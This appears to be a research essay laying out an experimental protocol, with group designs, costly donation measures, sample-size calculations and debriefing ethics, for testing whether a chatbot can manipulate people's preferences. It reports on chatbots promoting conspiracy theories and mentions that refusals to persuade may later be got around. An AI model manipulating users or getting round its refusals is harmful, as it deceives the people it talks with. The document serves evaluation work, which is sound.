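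The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can choose among methods such as benchmarks, simulations and studies with people, so a company can follow the code without offering anyone a costly choice.

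### The groups

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can make people care more about peat bogs. The evaluator picks a real charity, to be able to repeat the offer later, and randomly assigns people to these groups, which all run on the same days.

| Group | What people do | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading AI | talk for ten minutes with the model, which has instructions to win support for the bog charity | measures what people will pay after persuasion |
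| Neutral AI | talk for ten minutes with the same model about recipes | measures what people will pay without persuasion |
| Written claims | read what the persuading AI told someone else | separates the claims from the conversation |
| Persuading AI with a request | have the persuading conversation, then read a request from the researchers to give more, or to give less | limits the wish to please |
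| Neutral AI with a request | have the recipe conversation, then read one of the same two requests | limits the wish to please |

Giving each reader the written claims from one real conversation in a pilot study matches the content of the chatbot conversations on average. An ordinary leaflet would not work well because it might contain quite different facts from the ones the chatbot used. Researchers write only a short set of instructions for the chatbot, and the course of each conversation then depends on what the participant says (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*).

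The requests add four groups, because each of the two conversations needs one group asked for more and one asked for less. De Quidt and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that this kind of limit works well where good design has left some doubt. The evaluator should use the strong form, which asks for a favour, because people may learn less about what the researchers want from a mild prediction than they already have from the conversation.

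Strong requests leave a wider range of possible effects than weak ones. Suppose the chatbot appears to raise donations by 21p out of £1, and people respond to requests as they did when dividing a dollar. The true effect could then be anywhere from 3p to 39p with strong requests, but only from 15p to 27p with weak ones. An evaluator who can run more groups should also have the chatbot make the request in some of them, to bound the effect of people's wish to please it.

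The evaluator also has to decide how to handle refusals to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while several other leading models promoted them successfully. A small average effect could mean that a model persuades badly or that it seldom tries. The evaluator should report how often the model refuses separately from how well it persuades when it tries, because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

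### The measurements, step by step

1. Several days before the conversation, everyone states a price for a similar cause. Ruth says how much of a £1 bonus she would give up to have the researchers send £1 to a river charity. A random half of participants also estimate how much bog £1 restores, and earn 10p if they come close.
2. On the day, people talk with the chatbot or read the claims. The persuading AI may not mention sums of money or ask what anyone plans to give.
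3. A random half of participants get a button that lets them skip the offers, keep their new £1 bonus and spend the same amount of time on a dull task.
4. Everyone who has not skipped sees eight prices, from 5p to 90p, and says yes or no to each. Would they give up this much to have £1 sent to the bog charity? They then answer the same questions about the river charity. A computer picks one of the 16 answers at random, and the researchers carry it out.
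5. The people who estimated how much bog £1 restores do so again. Everyone also sees a link to a real petition from the bog charity.
6. Later, everyone receives an invitation to what looks like an unrelated study, with a new £1 and prices for four causes, including the bogs. A small random share of people receive it after two days and the rest after six weeks.

The price people put on the river charity before the conversation gives a baseline without anchoring what they later offer for bogs. The price they put on it afterwards shows whether the chatbot has only put them in a generous mood. If Ruth's price rises by 20p for both charities, she probably hasn't come to care more about bogs in particular.

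The skip button works like the box on the fundraisers' flyer in Chicago. Suppose we count each person who skips as offering nothing, and the chatbot raises the average price by 33p when people have to answer but by only 20p when they can skip. The other 13p came from people who would rather have avoided the question. The dull task matters because people might otherwise skip just to finish early.

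Participants answer the belief question after stating their prices so that it cannot influence those prices, although they may then adjust their estimates to justify what they offered. Asking only half of the participants for the earlier estimate shows whether giving it changed what people paid.

Wardle and colleagues recommend finding out how people see the chatbot before it starts arguing. They analysed transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and found that some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible. The same words can sound expert to one person and foolish to another, so an evaluator could ask people beforehand what they expect the chatbot to know and whose interests they think it serves, then compare how far prices move among people with different answers.

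Economists call the disguised invitation an obfuscated follow-up. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart recommend it in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, their 2023 review of studies that give people information and measure how they respond. Walter's second survey on Ukraine worked similarly, but asked for opinions instead of money. Offering four causes helps to hide which one matters, and researchers can measure how many participants guessed the study's purpose by asking them about it at the end. Researchers could also show participants the correct figures for each charity after they choose and let them choose again, as in the test with the dominated funds.

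### Reading the results

The table compares people who talked with the persuading AI to people who talked about recipes. "Beyond pleasing" means the lowest estimate from the requests is still above zero.

| Price for the bog charity | Beliefs about it | Beyond pleasing? | Price six weeks later | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | unchanged | yes | still up | preference change |
| up | changed | yes | up until people see the correct figures | lasting belief change |
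| up | unchanged | no | no difference | compliance |
| up | unchanged | yes | no difference, even after two days | passing attention, or a wish to please the chatbot |
| up | unchanged | yes | no difference, but still up after two days | a real want that faded |
| up, and as much for rivers | unchanged | yes or no | no difference | a generous mood |
| no difference, but more people sign the petition | unchanged | not applicable | no difference | mobilisation |
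| no difference | changed | not applicable | no difference | belief change too small to affect the choice |

A change in preferences is the finding the evaluator cares about most and the hardest one to establish. The price must rise by more than politeness can explain, and some of the rise must last, while beliefs stay the same. The estimate of beliefs must be precise enough to rule out a shift that would explain the rise, because failing to detect a shift does not show that there was none. Suppose people in the comparison group value each square metre of bog at 2p, and the chatbot has raised the average price by 12p. Convincing people that the donation restores an extra 6 square metres would account for the whole increase, so the estimate must rule out a shift of that size.

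The chatbot may also have changed a belief that nobody asked about, such as whether the charity is honest or whether other people are giving. Asking participants to explain their choice in their own words might reveal some of these beliefs, but not all of them. So even the best pattern of results can show only that a preference change is likely, not prove it.

Beliefs can also change without much effect on behaviour, as in the last row. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories, people believed the theories more but hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts. Arguments against the theories had a large effect on the posts. People gave up nothing by writing the posts, and nobody else would read them, so the posts may not predict what people would do when their own money or reputation was at stake.

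Mobilisation needs a separate measure because the comparison group receives the same paid offer. The chatbot's influence on people who already cared about bogs may appear only in something they have to do on their own initiative, like following a link to a petition. As in the earlier petition experiments, some of the extra signatures could still come from people who want to please the chatbot.

An evaluator should publish the table and the planned calculations before collecting data. With two charities, several groups and two dates, some comparison is likely to look interesting by chance. The evaluator should also decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Otherwise, a model could pass because the study was too small to detect anything.

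### How many people it takes

Google DeepMind's donation rates, 12.1% with the cards and 14.7% with explicit steering, give a realistic idea of the numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two donation rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. That is

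7.85 × (0.106 + 0.125) ÷ 0.026² ≈ 2,700

The required sample grows quickly as the effect fades, because the effect is squared in the denominator. If a 2.6-point difference shrank to 14% of its size, as the AI's effect on policy opinions did after ten months, the evaluator would need about 128,000 people per group to detect the remaining difference of less than 0.4 points. At £2 each, the two groups would cost over half a million pounds.

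A better measure helps a lot. In the middle three rows of the next table, we assume that the amounts people would pay follow a bell curve, and that the chatbot shifts the whole curve by enough to raise donations from 12.1% to 14.7%. The last row uses Claude's 21.3p effect on donations to Save the Children, where individual donations had a standard deviation of about 40p.

| Measure | People per group on the day | People per group later, if 14% of the effect remains |
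|---|---|---|
| Whether people donate, from 12.1% to 14.7% | 2,700 | 128,000 |
| Whether people accept a price that half the comparison group accepts | 1,700 | 86,000 |
| The highest price each person would pay | 1,080 | 55,000 |
| The same, adjusted for a price stated beforehand | 690 | 35,000 |
| Amount donated, with an effect as large as Claude's | 55 | 2,800 |

A yes-or-no offer detects influence best when many people are close to changing their minds, so a price that half of them accept works better than one that only an eighth accept. A full list of prices works better still because it also detects when the price at which someone switches their answer moves from 10p to 20p.

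Asking people for a baseline price beforehand reduces the sample needed, because it accounts for some of the variation between generous and less generous people. If the baseline price has a correlation of ρ with the later price, a regression that includes it needs only 1 − ρ² times as many people. The table assumes a correlation of 0.6, which makes this multiplier 0.64. Subtracting the baseline price from the later one, as in the earlier calculation, would make it 0.8 at the same correlation. In a large sample, including the baseline in the regression doesn't reduce precision even if it predicts the later price poorly.

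Having each person make several choices helps for a similar reason, since any one answer may be careless. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.5, a study that averages four answers per person needs 62.5% as many people as a study that uses one, and a study that averages ten needs 55%. Adding more questions would never bring the figure below 50%, and participants would probably get bored long before it got close to that limit.

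Paying for only one answer keeps the cost down, but it can also weaken the protection against politeness. Suppose the donation is worth 20p to Ruth, and saying yes is worth 2p to her because it feels agreeable. If an offer at 40p will definitely count, the donation and the agreeable feeling come to 22p, and she refuses. If the offer has only one chance in 16 of counting, its expected cost is 2.5p and the donation's expected value is 1.25p, but she still gets the full 2p for saying yes. Now she gains 3.25p for 2.5p, so she accepts. In the earlier model, with q as the chance that the answer counts, she accepts when

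v + d/q > c

and a wish to please worth 2p acts like one worth 32p. The evaluator can deal with this by using the same random draw in the groups that receive requests, so that their limits include the exaggerated politeness. It would also be sensible to give some participants a single offer that definitely counts and see whether they accept less often.

With larger stakes, participants give up more money if they choose out of politeness. Larger stakes don't necessarily reduce the number of participants needed, because a £10 bonus may increase the differences between participants as much as it increases the effect. The evaluator could try two bonus sizes in the pilot before choosing one.

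Another way to save money is to ask an easier question. Detecting the last 3p of Claude's effect takes about 2,800 people per group, but about 430 would usually be enough to show that less than half of the original 21p remained. An upper limit like this may be enough for a decision about releasing a model.

If a new model were as persuasive as Claude, the whole protocol would be feasible with around 11,200 people, slightly more than the 10,101 in Google DeepMind's study. Assuming that 70% of people return, the share Walter achieved, the persuading and neutral groups would each need about 4,000 people for the check after six weeks. Each would need another 300 or so for the check after two days, if half of the effect lasted that long. The other five groups do not need a follow-up, and 500 people in each would put the limits on politeness within about 5p.

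The same arithmetic shows that a small study can miss a large effect. If Google DeepMind had divided the 610 participants in its Gemini 3 Pro test equally among three groups, donations would have had to rise from 12% to more than 22% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Whether a study triggers an alert should therefore depend on the largest effect consistent with its data, not on whether the result is statistically significant. Otherwise, recruiting fewer people would make an alert less likely, even if the effect were just as large.

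### Deception and debriefing

Experimental economists generally refuse to lie to participants, partly because people who expect tricks stop believing that the payments are real. An influence evaluation can avoid most outright lies by using a real charity and carrying out the choices it promises to. But it can't easily tell participants the chatbot's aim, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people the chatbot's instructions halved the effect. The consent form can truthfully say that the chatbot may argue for a position, that the researchers will explain some details only at the end, and that they may send invitations to other studies under different names.

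Someone outside the project should approve these omissions. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee at Google DeepMind chaired by independent academics. At the end of the study, the researchers showed participants a video and a written explanation, then made them pass a quiz about it.

A thorough debriefing like this conflicts with a delayed check, because a correction can reverse the chatbot's effect. If the evaluator explains everything on the first day, the second offer measures the effect that remains after an explanation that people in ordinary life don't get. If the evaluator waits six weeks, some participants may spend that time believing something false.

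The evaluator could handle this by using separate groups. In the groups with a delayed check, the chatbot would make only true claims, and the full explanation could wait until after that check. In another group, the chatbot could mislead people about something harmless, and the researchers would correct it immediately. However, Costello and colleagues found that chatbots became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when they had to be accurate, so researchers would learn little from the delayed check about how long a dishonest chatbot's influence lasts. Models also make mistakes when told to be accurate, so someone would have to review the transcripts within a day or so and correct any false claim that could do harm.

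Everyone should receive the explanation eventually, including people who ignore the second invitation. It should also be useful to participants who argued with the chatbot and won. Wardle and colleagues warn that attempted persuasion can strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, and someone who leaves angrier than before may not recognise that as an effect. Wardle and colleagues also raise privacy concerns, since people tell chatbots personal things. This protocol would store the transcripts with a record of each person's payments and causes, so the evaluator should remove names and other identifying details before sharing anything.

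### Whose money is at stake

If a chatbot has manipulated Ruth into giving away part of her pay, it seems unfair not to return the money. But if she knows beforehand that she will get it back, her choice costs her nothing. A surprise refund solves the problem only once, because people who do many online studies talk to one another and would soon expect refunds from all researchers.

A better solution is to wait until after the final debriefing and then pay every participant the same extra sum, at least as large as the most anyone could have given up. The charity keeps its donation, and nobody ends up with less than the original bonus. The payment could still become widely known, but Ruth would have no reason to give more because of it, since she would receive it whatever she chose.

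The same stakes can also matter more to some people than to others. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour care equally about bogs, but an extra pound matters twice as much to her. If he would pay 40p, she would pay 20p. A chatbot that makes both of them care 50% more raises his price by 20p and hers by 10p, so an average in pence gives less weight to its influence on her. Dividing what each person would pay the bog charity by what they would pay the river charity corrects for this. If both would originally have paid the two charities equally, each would now pay 1.5 times as much for bogs as for rivers, and the equal ratios show that the chatbot influenced them equally.

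This problem limits how far an evaluator can raise the stakes. A £10 bonus might be a pleasant extra for one participant but cover a week's bus fares for another, who might also feel unable to turn down the study. Any money people can give up should come on top of fair pay for their time. Evaluators could also check the results with a choice that takes time, such as doing a few more minutes of a dull task to raise money for the charity, although some people are short of time too.

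### Captive listeners and simulated ones

Paid participants also have to listen to what the model says. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI models persuade people better than experts do in studies, yet there is no evidence of comparable influence in the real world. Small changes in donations or votes would be hard to notice outside an experiment, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they are not happening. Still, an evaluator could easily let some participants close the chat whenever they like without losing pay. If most of them leave after one message, the effect of a compulsory ten-minute conversation greatly overstates what the model would achieve with people who are free to ignore it.

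Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person actually changes their view, and that a test that replaces participants with simulated users, language models instructed to behave like people, is only as good as the simulation. Simulated users are still useful before any human takes part. They are cheap, need no debriefing, and can help an evaluator find faulty instructions or count a chatbot's manipulative tactics.

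The objection is stronger for costly choices. A model playing Ruth has no bonus to lose, so its answer that it would give up 40p is a prediction of what she would do. An evaluator could use such predictions to screen minor updates between full studies, after checking them against the prices real participants have already paid. But a new model may persuade in a way no earlier participant has encountered, and there would then be no human choices to base the simulation on.
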